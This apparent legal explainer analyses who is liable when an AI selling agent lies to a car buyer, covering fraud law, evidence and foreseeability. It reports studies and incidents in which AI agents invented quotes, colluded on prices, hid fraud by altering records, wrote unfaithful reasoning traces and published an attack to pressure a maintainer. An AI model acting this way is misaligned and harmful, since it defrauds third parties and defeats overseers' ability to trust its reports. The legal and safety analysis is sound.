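# Who Is Liable When a User's AI Agent Commits Fraud to Fulfil an Innocent Request

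## The case, the parties and what counts as fraud

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as sending messages or making payments, to reach a goal that someone has set. An agent that bargains with strangers can make false statements that nobody told it to make and that its user doesn't know about. Liability is then hard to assign. Fraud law developed around people who knowingly tell others falsehoods, but here the user said nothing untrue, and a court cannot fine or imprison the software that made the false statements.

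According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, an AI agent usually consists of a model that interprets an open-ended instruction and breaks it into steps, tools through which it acts on other systems, and a memory of past interactions and user data. Some agents ask for confirmation before each action, while others act on their own once someone has configured them.

### The car sale

Suppose a woman tells an agent to sell her car this week for as much as it can get. The agent has seen an invoice in her email for repairs after a crash, but it writes to a buyer that the car was never in an accident and makes up a service record. The buyer pays $14,000 for a car worth $9,000. The woman never sees the messages. A resale app supplied the agent and takes a 5% commission of $700, and an AI laboratory trained the model.

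The buyer overpaid by $5,000. After commission, the seller kept $13,300 instead of the $8,550 she would have kept at the car's real value, so the false statements gained her $4,750 and the app $250. The laboratory earns what the app pays to use the model, and the price of one car is unlikely to change that amount.

In a business variant, a car dealer uses the same agent to sell its own cars. The messages and prices are the same, but there is no app and no commission, and the dealer keeps the whole $14,000.

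The word "lied" here describes the agent's conduct, which was to send a false statement while the true facts were in its records. Whether software can know or intend anything in the legal sense is a separate and mostly unsettled question. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, heard a dispute over a shopping agent. Judge John Hinderaker asked at the hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia.

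### User, deployer and developer

The *user* is the person or business whose goal the agent pursues, here the woman selling her car. The *deployer* is the business that configures an agent and offers it to users or runs it for itself, here the resale app. The *developer* is the company that trained the underlying model, here the laboratory.

One company can hold two of these roles. The dealer is both user and deployer, since it runs the agent to sell its own cars. A laboratory that offers its own selling agent directly to the public is both developer and deployer. If the resale app had trained the laboratory's model further on records of past sales, it would also have done some of a developer's work. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, lists seven steps between raw data and a working system, including training the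 model, adapting it to a task, testing it and monitoring it in use. A different firm may carry out each step, sometimes in a different country, or one firm may carry out several.

The buyer saw only a series of messages about a car, so he would struggle to tell where the fault lies. It might be in how the laboratory trained the model, in an instruction from the app to get the highest price, or in a test that nobody ran.

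### The elements of civil fraud

American states define civil fraud in similar terms. In *Islam v Audi Manhattan* (2025), a case about a used car with earlier damage, the New York Appellate Division listed five elements: a material misrepresentation of fact, knowledge that it is false, intent to induce reliance, justifiable reliance, and damages. Massachusetts's model jury instruction, *Intentional Misrepresentation or Fraud* (2024), splits these into six elements and accepts recklessness about the truth in place of knowledge. Lawyers call the required knowledge or recklessness *scienter*.

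| Element | In the car sale | Whose mind matters |
|---|---|---|
| False statement of a material fact | The car had been in a crash; the service record was invented | Nobody's |
| Scienter | The agent had seen the invoice; the user never saw the messages | The defendant's |
| Intent that the buyer rely on the statement | The messages served to close the sale | The defendant's |
| Justifiable reliance | The buyer believed the messages and paid | The buyer's |
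| Loss | $5,000 | Nobody's |

The agent's conduct meets the first element on its face. Under the Massachusetts instruction, a statement is one of fact if somebody can determine with certainty whether it is true. The instruction gives the example of a seller who claims that a used car has a brand new engine. A statement about a car's accident history is also one of fact. The statement is material if a reasonable buyer would have cared about it and it was one of the main reasons for this buyer's decision.

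In Massachusetts, a seller who simply fails to mention a defect does not ordinarily commit fraud unless a special duty requires disclosure. But a seller who speaks about a matter must disclose the important facts he or she knows about it, so a half-truth counts as a false statement. The agent therefore had some room to bargain hard without deceiving anyone, but denying the crash went well beyond it.

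Reliance depends on the buyer, who is human and can testify. He had no duty to investigate, so he doesn't lose his claim merely because an independent inspection would have exposed the crash. He would lose it if he had known the truth, if the falsehood had been obvious, or if someone had disclosed the crash to him. In the Audi case, the buyer said that the dealer had given him a false vehicle history report that omitted damage from September 2015. The dealer produced a report that showed the damage, was dated the day of the sale and had the buyer's signature on it, and the New York Appellate Division upheld the dismissal of his claim. In the car sale considered here, nobody showed the buyer any such disclosure.

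A Massachusetts jury calculates the buyer's loss by subtracting the value of what the buyer received from the value of what the seller described. If an accident-free car with that service record would have been worth the $14,000 he paid, his loss is $5,000.

Scienter and intent are the difficult elements to establish. The woman presumably knows that her car was in a crash, since the invoice is in her email, but she doesn't know that anyone has told the buyer otherwise. To know that a statement is false, a person needs to know both the facts and the statement, and only the agent's records contained both. Recklessness is a broader standard, since a Massachusetts jury may find a defendant reckless if a little diligence would have revealed the truth, even if the defendant believed the statement. But that rule still assumes that the defendant made the statement.

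States also differ on what the speaker must have intended. In Massachusetts, the buyer must prove that the defendant meant him to rely on the statement, but not that the defendant meant to deceive him. New Mexico's jury instruction, NMOneSource's *Fraud*, requires an intent to deceive as well. The difference could matter for software, because a message that an agent sends to close a sale can fairly be described as meant to get the buyer to act on it, but an intent to deceive is harder to find in a system told only to sell a car.

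English law calls the equivalent wrong *deceit*. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, considered false statements by chatbots. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce thought deceit could arise only if the developer or user intended the AI to produce the false output, or was reckless about its truth, and also intended that someone would believe it. On that view, what the agent "knew" is irrelevant, and the buyer must show that a person or company had the guilty state of mind.

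### Civil and criminal liability

The same messages can lead to civil and criminal cases. In a civil case, the buyer sues to be compensated for the money he lost. Under the Massachusetts instruction, jurors may not use ordinary fraud damages to punish the defendant. In a criminal case, a public prosecutor charges the defendant on behalf of the state, and the aim is to punish the defendant with a fine or prison.

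In a civil case, a Massachusetts buyer must prove each element of fraud by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that it is more likely true than not. New Mexico requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard. In a criminal case, the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and must usually also prove *mens rea*, the guilty state of mind that a crime requires. For fraud, this is normally an intent to defraud. Recklessness that would make the woman liable for $5,000 in a civil court may therefore not be a crime.

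Some offences cover recklessness, but even these are hard to apply to an agent's actions. The Law Commission discusses an example very close to the business variant, in which a company lets an AI system write to investors, the system learns that false statements bring in more agreements, and no employee reads the messages. An English statute of 2012 makes it a crime to make such statements knowingly or recklessly. The commission thought it difficult to show that the company knew of statements that nobody had checked. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably, which may also be difficult if the company had tested the system and thought falsehoods very unlikely. If neither knowledge nor recklessness can be proved, nobody has committed an offence, even though investors have lost money to false statements.

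The commission calls such a result a liability gap, but it does not treat every gap as a defect. People and companies also cause harm for which no one is liable.

### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Human beings and companies are legal persons, but AI systems are not, so, as the Law Commission points out, nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system. Even if the buyer could win a judgment against the agent, the agent has no money to pay it.

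Lawmakers could change this. Legal systems have given some form of personality to temples in India and a river in New Zealand, and in 2017 the European Parliament raised the question of a new category for robots, though nothing came of it. An AI system with its own assets could fill some liability gaps. It could also shield its makers from liability, and this objection seems to carry the most weight with legislators and judges. Air Canada tried a similar defence after refusing to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised a passenger. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026).

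In the United States, the clearest recent ruling concerns computer access. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser assistant shops on Amazon's site for users, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the question as new to the courts. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity and lifted an order that had barred the assistant from the site. The court reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user was the one who gained access to Amazon's computers (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but it left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

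The judges confined their ruling to the meaning of "access", so it does not establish that the woman in the car sale told the lie because the agent was her tool. They expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions in tort, the branch of civil law that includes fraud. Eric Goldman, in comments that follow McCarthy's account, reads the opinion as an invitation to look closely at what an agent's provider does for its users. A provider that does enough may become the legally relevant actor itself.

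State legislators have approached the same point through the defences available to defendants. Baker McKenzie describes a 2025 California law that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability.

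The agent's conduct still matters legally. Gervais and Nay, whose proposal the law firm Jones Walker summarises, argue that a court can use what an AI system did to assign intent and responsibility to someone else, without treating the system as a person. The candidates in the car sale are the woman, the resale app and the laboratory.

### How innocent was the user?

A request is innocent if the person making it wants a lawful result and neither asks for deception nor knows of it. A court might treat people who fit this definition quite differently from one another.

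Suppose the woman had told the agent to list the car at $9,000 and to answer questions from her written description, which mentioned the crash, but the agent had still denied the crash. Her instruction would have been specific and harmless, and she would have given the agent the truth. It is hard to see what else she should have done.

In this case, the user gave the agent a broad goal, to get a high price within a week. There is nothing wrong with that goal, but she set no limits on how the agent could pursue it and did not read the messages it sent to buyers. Whether that was careless depends partly on what an ordinary person should expect such an agent to do, and partly on whether the app let her approve messages before they went out.

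Now suppose the buyer had sent her a message saying he was glad the car had never been in a crash. She saw the notification on her phone and swiped it away because she suspected something was wrong and preferred not to know. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and courts often treat it much like knowledge. She would no longer be innocent when she took the money, even though she had made the request innocently.

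Companies vary in the same way. One may have tested its agent for false claims and blocked them, another may have tuned its agent for price and never read a sample of its messages, and a third may have noticed a run of complaints and stopped opening them. In *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, Coyle makes a similar distinction for agents that shop on a consumer's behalf. An agent that picks a more expensive subscription on its own has usually just performed badly. Coyle does not rule out fraud if the provider knowingly deployed a system that predictably favours the provider's revenue and presented the result as what the customer had asked for, though she expects such cases to be rare and to depend on the evidence.

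### Three questions

Any claim or charge that arises from the car sale raises three questions: whose act was it, whose state of mind counts, and who pays? In an ordinary fraud, one person is the answer to all three, but with an AI agent the answers can differ. A court might treat the messages as the dealer's own statements because the dealer put the agent forward to speak for it, find that nobody at the dealership knew or suspected they were false, and still make the dealer repay the buyer under a rule that doesn't require intent. *Respondeat superior* makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong themselves. Product liability depends instead on a defect in what the developer or deployer supplied.

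## Establishing what the agent did and whether it could be foreseen

A court cannot answer any of these questions until it knows what happened between the woman's request and the buyer's payment. The buyer can produce the messages he received, and the woman can say what she asked for, but the app and the laboratory hold nearly all the evidence of what happened in between.

### Rebuilding the chain of events

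*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) treats the interaction log as the main evidence in a case about an AI agent. A full log is a timestamped record of the user's inputs, the agent's outputs, the tools it used, its intermediate reasoning and any changes in the system's state. In the car sale, a lawyer would want all five kinds of record and would start by putting them in chronological order.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
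|---|---|---|
| The user's words | She asked for a quick sale at a high price and didn't ask for a lie | What she said outside the app, and what she expected the agent to do |
| The app's standing instructions | What the app told the agent to aim for and what it forbade | Why the staff chose those words, and how far they shaped a particular message |
| The model's reasoning trace | Which facts the model wrote about before it acted | Whether that text reflects what really produced the message |
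| Actions and messages | What the agent opened and when, and what the buyer read | What any human being knew |
| Warnings and approvals | What the screen displayed and what she tapped | Whether she read or understood it |

Anything else the woman told the agent matters as well as her request. A remark she made a month earlier, such as "don't bring up the crash", could change the case completely if it is in the agent's memory. Her settings matter too, above all whether she chose to let the agent send messages without her approval.

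The deployer writes the app's standing instructions, often called the system prompt, and the model receives them with each user's request. An instruction to keep buyers positive about a car's condition would count against the deployer, while one that forbade false statements would help its defense. The deployer may revise the instructions often, so the lawyer needs the version in force on the day of the sale.

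The agent's actions are usually the easiest part to prove, because other people have records of them. The email provider may have recorded when the agent opened the invoice, and the buyer still has his messages. But opening an invoice on Monday doesn't mean that the agent still had its contents on Thursday. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task compresses its earlier work into shorter notes. Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run businesses, suspected in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that one model did worse when it reasoned at greater length, because it then compressed its history more often and remembered less. If the agent had lost the detail about the crash, its denial was a mistake. The lawyer should ask for the text that the model received when it wrote the denial, because that explanation fails if the text included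 the invoice.

The agent may also have invented the service record innocently, since models sometimes make up documents for no apparent reason. Yao discusses *Mata v Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. An agent that needs a service history and can't find one might fill the gap in the same way. The buyer is just as badly off, but filling gaps and hiding bad news are different faults, and a company would need different tests to find them.

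A model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working out what to do, is good evidence that the model was aware of the invoice if the trace mentions it, for example by noting that the invoice would lower the price and should stay out of the conversation. A trace that omits the invoice proves little, because traces may not be faithful to what drove the model's behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a report published by the AI developer Anthropic, treats them with caution for this reason. In one of its simulations, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had read documents that pointed to fraud and helped to conceal it without ever writing that it was doing so.

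Warnings vary a great deal in value. The woman learns of a general risk if a notice at installation says that the agent can make mistakes. She learns of this particular lie only if she is asked to approve the sentence "the car has never been in an accident", and if she approved it she is no longer an innocent user. Yao points out that a single permission request at setup does little once an agent has been acting on its own for some time.

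Running the same model again on the same inputs can show how often it lies in that situation, but not what happened in the original run, because the model may behave differently each time. In the fraud simulation, for example, GPT-5.5 altered company records in 13 of 20 runs.

The buyer depends on his opponents for most of these records. Yao proposes that whoever controls the logging should have to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, actions, approvals and permissions. If records are missing or selective, a court could infer that the missing material would have been unfavourable to that party, or make that party disprove the claim. Without some such rule, an app's operator might be better off keeping no logs. But the rule would be harsh on a private person who runs an agent on her own computer and does not know what it records.

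### Tool use, joint planning and drift

Once the records are in order, a court can ask how far the false statements were part of the task the woman set. Yao's June 2026 paper sorts interactions between people and AI systems into three types. In *pure tool use*, the person controls each step, as the woman would if she asked a chatbot to draft a reply and sent it herself. In *collaborative planning*, the person sets the goal and the agent works out the steps, or the agent gives advice and the person carries it out. In *autonomous drift*, the agent changes its own goals or starts something new without checking with the user.

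Yao applies these labels to the harmful step and not to the whole incident, by putting four questions to the log:

1. Did a person set an overall goal? The woman did: sell the car this week for as much as possible.
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step? It does, since the buyer was more likely to pay $14,000 if he believed that the car had never been in a crash.
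3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions? Sending messages was, but nobody had given it permission to lie.
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary, for example by affecting a third party or having legal consequences, without confirmation? It did both, and the woman never saw the messages.

The car sale is therefore collaborative planning, because the agent pursued the woman's own goal by a means that nobody had authorised. It would have been drift if the agent had started buying other people's cars to resell. The answer to the fourth question doesn't change the label, but in Yao's scheme it means the agent should have asked first.

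Some experimental evidence suggests that most cases will look like this one. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay gave an agent the same programming task 50 times and introduced failures as it worked, such as missing software and wrong file permissions. The agent changed its methods freely but never replaced its goal, even when it gave up. Programming is very different from selling cars, but if agents generally keep the goal and improvise the means, lies told to close a deal will mostly fall under collaborative planning.

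The line between collaborative planning and drift is less clear than Yao's four questions suggest. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Yao puts the writing of the attack close to drift, because nothing in the operator's instructions supported it. Lynch and colleagues describe the attack as an attempt to force the maintainer to reverse his decision. On that description, the attack was a means of getting the code accepted, so it would count as collaborative planning under Yao's second question. Since Yao attaches different liability rules to the types, defendants would have good reason to dispute the classification. The scheme is one scholar's proposal and doesn't bind any court.

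### Bargaining talk and false statements of fact

Some statements in the records will be untrue but not fraudulent. Negotiators routinely understate the most they would pay or overstate the least they would accept, and the other side expects this. Suppose the agent had written that the seller couldn't go below $14,000, when she would have taken $12,000. That misstates her bargaining position, and the buyer could have tested it by offering less. Claims like this, or an invented budget ceiling on the buyer's side, are often not statements of material fact.

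A claim that another buyer has offered $13,500 is different, because it describes an event that either happened or didn't. It also gives the buyer a reason to think the car is worth about that much. If the other buyer doesn't exist, the claim may well count as a false statement of fact under the Massachusetts instruction, since someone could establish with certainty whether anyone had made the offer. "There has been a lot of interest" is somewhere in between.

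Small changes in wording can turn a negotiating position into a statement of fact. A company's agent that writes "our budget is $10,000" is probably stating a position. If it writes that the board voted on Tuesday to spend no more than $10,000, it is describing a decision that can be checked against the company's minutes.

The statements in the car sale are clearly not borderline. A repair invoice disproves the first, and a garage could confirm or deny each entry in the second.

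### Experiments in which agents deceived others

Several research groups have watched agents make false statements while pursuing lawful goals. How relevant these findings are to an innocent user depends largely on how the researchers worded those goals.

Gervais and Nay ran the experiment closest to the woman's request. They had two AI agents negotiate a software licence with each other in 100 sessions. One had instructions to minimise cost, keep its options open and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a script or a template. Every session ended in agreement, typically in less than half the permitted exchanges. The agents opened with extreme prices, made up budget ceilings and claimed cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

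Nobody had told these agents to mislead anyone, so the prompt was innocent. But the deception was mostly mild. An extreme opening price isn't a false statement, and an invented ceiling is often bargaining talk. Gervais and Nay call the misrepresentation consistent but don't count the sessions that contained it. The other party was also software, and an AI coding agent designed and ran the experiments with little human direction. The sessions show that an ordinary commercial goal can lead an agent to invent constraints, but they are weaker evidence that it would invent a service record.

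More serious falsehoods appear in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and negotiates with suppliers by email. According to Claude World, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut after telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer "ordering 500+ units monthly exclusively from you", when it had also bought from the supplier's competitors. It also cited competitors' prices that appeared nowhere in the simulation. The supplier could have checked the number of units in its own books but could not have checked the claim of exclusivity, so that claim looks much more like fraud than haggling.

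Deception has varied among later models from the same developer. In May 2026 Andon Labs found no deception by Claude Opus 4.8, though the model still fixed prices with competitors. Twelve days later, its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from another distributor. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported in August that Claude Opus 5 had also made up competitors' quotes. This kind of false claim can support a fraud case.

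It isn't clear that the lies increased profits. Opus 4.8 negotiated poorly, accepting prices about twice as high as those its predecessor, Opus 4.7, got from suppliers. But Opus 4.8 also sent far more money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its machine mostly empty, so honesty may have had little to do with its results. Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six competitive runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

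Vending-Bench's instructions are much less innocent than the woman's. They tell the model to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. An honest employee wouldn't take this from a manager as permission to invent quotes, and arguably an honest model shouldn't either, but the phrase suggests that the usual limits are off. The competitive version could be harsher still. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety report for its Claude Mythos Preview model, quotes a prompt that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), where a Claude model ran a real shop in the company's office, the model was simply told to generate profits by stocking popular products. We would learn more about an ordinary seller from a result obtained under that wording than from one obtained under Vending-Bench's.

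The models also often recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned in one case that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. An agent that thinks this way might behave better towards a real buyer, so the simulations may overstate the danger. But an agent that sees only a series of messages might not recognise that a buyer is real.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School describe a wider test of 20 commercially available models from several developers. Each started with $500 and had to maximise profit from a simulated vending machine over a year. The researchers neither told the agents to cut legal or ethical corners nor forbade them to. Some agents denied refunds by claiming that defects were normal variation, some invented company policies to avoid returns,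 and some colluded on prices. A claim about company policy is a statement of fact that someone can check, but calling a defect normal variation is closer to opinion.

This prompt was more neutral than "do whatever it takes", though a single target with no stated limits still puts some pressure on an agent. The agents also paid a fee for the computing they used, and some began to reject refund requests without considering them, to reduce that fee. The study broadens the evidence more than it independently confirms it, because Andon Labs collaborated on it. The Gazette gives no rates of misconduct either. Soltes says the misconduct was deliberate, but to the extent that he relies on the agents' reasoning logs, his interpretation is open to the same doubt as any other interpretation of such logs.

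In the fraud simulation by Lynch and colleagues, the user was guilty. Marcus, a fictional founder closing his company, asked an agent to tell investors that $180,000 remained for distribution. The files showed a $35,000 payment to Marcus and a lawyer's instruction not to send any figure before she had approved it. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notices and then drafted a friendly reply to a suspicious investor, leaving out the payment. When Marcus called the payment an outdated planning entry, the agent replaced it in the accounts with a vague reserve. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes.

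The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models and counted the runs in which the agent altered company records to hide evidence. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20, Grok 4.3 in 19, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The researchers warn against ranking models by these figures because they searched for scenarios that produced failures and tuned this one mainly against two models. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, scored the runs.

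Marcus's requests were plainly not innocent, so the results can't show what an agent does for an honest user. They are still relevant to the invoice, because in both cases the agent had documents in its files that contradicted what it was telling an outsider, and having read them didn't reliably stop it. But in other runs, GPT-5.5 once refused to send the notice and once warned the investors without Marcus's knowledge.

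A vague request can also come from someone who would rather not ask for a lie openly. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that people cheated more when they could delegate to an AI agent than when they acted themselves, especially if they only had to set a general goal. The research comprised 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. When people gave fully unethical instructions, machines carried them out far more often than human agents did, and specific prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. Because these findings are about groups, they are not evidence that the woman in the car sale secretly wanted a lie, but they give a court a reason to look at her other messages before accepting that she was innocent.

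### Incidents in real use

Yao describes two incidents outside the laboratory that partly resemble the car sale. In the first, an agent published an attack on the software maintainer. Its operator had given it broad freedom to find bugs, propose code changes and write blog posts, and reportedly didn't review the post before it appeared. Like the car buyer, the maintainer was a third party harmed by a statement that no human had checked, but the harm was to his reputation rather than his finances.

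In the second case, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. His request was as innocent as the woman's. But a promise made without authority isn't in itself a lie about a fact, so the dispute was closer to a contract dispute than to a fraud case.

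Neither agent made up a fact to get someone's money. The evidence that agents do this comes from the simulations, and none of those involved an agent selling a used car to a human despite having proof of the car's defects.

### What each party could have foreseen

Foreseeability is also a legal test in negligence, but the first step is to establish what each party could have known by the day of the sale. The answer depends on how one describes the event. Nobody could have predicted that this agent would invent this service record for this buyer, but it was much easier to predict that an agent told to get a high price might sometimes lie to get it. Yao notes that some scholars would judge foreseeability at this general level, and accepts that doing so can help to establish a duty of care. Yao doubts that it helps to divide the blame, since several parties may have been able to foresee the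 same danger.

The woman can most plausibly claim to have been surprised. She was selling one car, and private sellers don't ordinarily have reason to read reports on simulated vending machines. If the app gave only a general warning that its agent makes mistakes, she still wouldn't know that it might deny the car had been in a crash. Her claim would be weaker if the agent had lied for her before, or if the app had warned her specifically about false claims and offered to show her each message. It will also weaken if such behaviour becomes common knowledge.

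A dealer using the same agent and the same instruction is in a different position. It sells cars every week, so it can read a sample of the messages and compare them with its own repair records. It is also part of the audience for articles like TechRepublic's, which in August 2026 advised companies to forbid agents from making false claims to counterparties and to have people review claims above a certain level of risk. After such advice, a dealer that never read any of the messages would find it hard to argue that nothing could have alerted it.

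The app will generally find it hard to plead that it could not have foreseen the fraud, though the plea may succeed on particular facts. Gervais and Nay argue that evidence of strategic deception narrows "the range of plausible ignorance" for companies that deploy negotiating agents. The app chose to offer an agent that bargains, wrote its standing instructions and could have tested it on cars with known defects. It might answer that it did test the agent and found nothing, but a small test can easily miss rare lies. If the agent lies in one sale out of 100, a test of 20 sales will show no lies about 82% of the time, yet the agent will lie in about 100 of every 10,000 sales. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which committed no fraud in the fraud simulation, could have a true rate as high as 16% by the statistical method that Lynch and colleagues used.

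The choice of test also matters. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, but it lied to suppliers about rival quotes. Andon Labs speculates that the model's willingness to misbehave depends on how easily others could detect the conduct, but cautions against reading too much into one evaluation. If that is roughly right, testing an app's agent only for blatant crimes would make the agent seem honest and miss the lies that sellers are most tempted to tell.

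The laboratory knows the most about the model. If it had trained one of the models in these studies, it could hardly deny knowing that such models sometimes deceive people in pursuit of a commercial goal, at least for sales after the results came out. A good result for an earlier model would help it only a little, since Anthropic's customers could not reliably infer anything about Fable 5 from Opus 4.8's clean record. But the laboratory knows the least about the sale, and may not have known that the app would tell the agent to push for the highest price or give it access to an inbox containing a repair invoice. The app was therefore better able to foresee when a lie would cost a buyer $5,000.

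## Deciding whether anyone had the intent that fraud requires

Both the civil claim and the crime of fraud require a guilty state of mind, and a court has to find it in a human being. Someone who could have foreseen a lie may have been careless, but that is not enough for fraud. The people who had the required intent could include the woman who sold the car. At the two companies, the most likely candidates are a product manager who wrote the resale app's standing instructions and an engineer who helped train the laboratory's model.

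### What the buyer or a prosecutor must prove

Federal prosecutors would probably consider wire fraud first. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1343, it is a crime to devise a scheme to defraud, or to get money by false pretences, and to send an interstate electronic message, or cause one to be sent, to carry it out. The usual maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The defendant must have intended to defraud, so a person who acted in good faith is not guilty, however much the buyer lost. Some federal appeals courts also accept reckless indifference to the truth, but the defendant must personally have been indifferent.

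Section 2(b) of the same title punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal crime if he or she had done it directly. A prosecutor can therefore charge a person who never wrote or sent a false message, but must still prove that this person had a guilty mind.

A charge of aiding and abetting would be no easier to prove. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, the defendant must have taken a deliberate step to further the crime, with the purpose of seeing it succeed. Someone must also have committed the crime. If the woman had no guilty mind and software cannot have one, there is no wire fraud for the product manager to have aided.

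For civil claims, the leading English case is *Derry v Peek*, which the House of Lords decided in 1889. The directors of a tramway company had issued a prospectus saying that the company had the right to use steam power. The company needed the Board of Trade's consent, which the directors assumed it would get, but the Board of Trade largely refused. An investor who had relied on the prospectus sued for deceit and lost, because the directors had honestly believed what they wrote. Lord Herschell explained that a false statement is fraudulent if the person making it knows it is false, doesn't believe it is true, or is reckless about whether it is true. An honest belief is a defence even if the person had no reasonable grounds for it.

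American courts often start from section 526 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of case law by the American Law Institute. Under that section, a misrepresentation is fraudulent if its maker knows or believes that it is untrue, is less confident in it than he states or implies, or knows that he lacks the basis for it that he states or implies. Suppose a seller says that he has checked the records and the car has never been in an accident. If he hasn't checked and the car has been in one, his statement is fraudulent even if he believed that it hadn't.

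The woman doesn't meet any of these tests. She wanted a good price, had no scheme to deceive anyone and didn't know that the statements existed. The buyer could argue, on a literal reading of *Derry v Peek*, that she had no belief that the agent's messages were true because she let it write to buyers without reading them. But the directors in that case knew what their prospectus said, and Lord Herschell was describing people who make statements they don't believe. Applying his words to someone who doesn't know that anyone has made a statement would extend them considerably. The argument is somewhat stronger against a car dealership owner who chooses to send hundreds of unread messages to customers.

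Whether the product manager intended fraud depends on the wording of the instructions. Telling the agent to get the highest price is ordinary commerce. Telling it to assure every buyer that the car has a clean history would be a scheme to defraud, and the manager could be guilty without knowing about this car, since wire fraud doesn't require the defendant to know who the victims will be. Telling it to keep buyers positive about a car's condition is ambiguous, so a prosecutor would need other evidence, such as emails or test results, to show that the manager meant to encourage lying.

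The engineer is further from the sale, and training a model that can bargain isn't a scheme to defraud, even if the engineer knows that such models sometimes deceive people. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was speaking about digital assets but, according to Just Security, he also called the law technology neutral. A speech about charging policy doesn't bind a court, and a later administration could take a different view. Still, the engineer would probably be at risk of liability only if there were evidence of a dishonest purpose, such as a decision to reward the model in training for closing sales with false claims.

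### Acting through an innocent agent

Criminal law has long dealt with cases in which the person who performs the harmful act is blameless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes an old English case, *Saunders & Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder, but his wife was not, because she did not know about the poison. Lawyers call a person in the wife's position an *innocent agent*. The law treats the guilty person as having committed the crime, not merely as having helped.

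Section 2(b) is the federal version of this rule. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes an AI system as the "quintessential" innocent agent, because it can carry out a complicated plan but cannot have a guilty mind. That description fits cases in which the user is dishonest. If the woman had told the agent to deny the crash, she could not have defended herself by saying that software wrote the message. The same would be true if she had given it only a general goal but had chosen this agent because she hoped it would lie, though her hope would be much harder to prove.

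The doctrine fails in the car sale because the woman using the agent had no dishonest plan for it to carry out. In *Saunders*, the court could attribute the wife's act to her husband because he had poisoned the apple and meant to kill with it. Attributing the agent's messages to its user would establish that she sent them, but not that she knew they were false or meant to cheat anyone.

An agent can also involve other innocent people. Krook's paper is mainly about agents that hire people through online labour platforms, and the agent in the car sale could easily have done the same. Suppose it had paid a freelancer $30 to turn its invented service record into a neat document with a garage's logo. If the freelancer believed the record was genuine, he would be innocent too, and the buyer would have lost $5,000 without any person having been dishonest. If he suspected it was false and asked no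 questions, he might be the only person a prosecutor could convict, although he had earned only $30 and had not devised the fraud.

### Two innocent states of mind

The woman did know that her car had been in a crash, which is one of the two facts a dishonest seller would have known. An English court considered almost the same situation in *Armstrong v Strain* (1952). The owner of a bungalow knew it had serious defects. His estate agent, who didn't know about them, gave the buyers a misleadingly favourable account of its condition. The owner hadn't told him to and didn't know he had.

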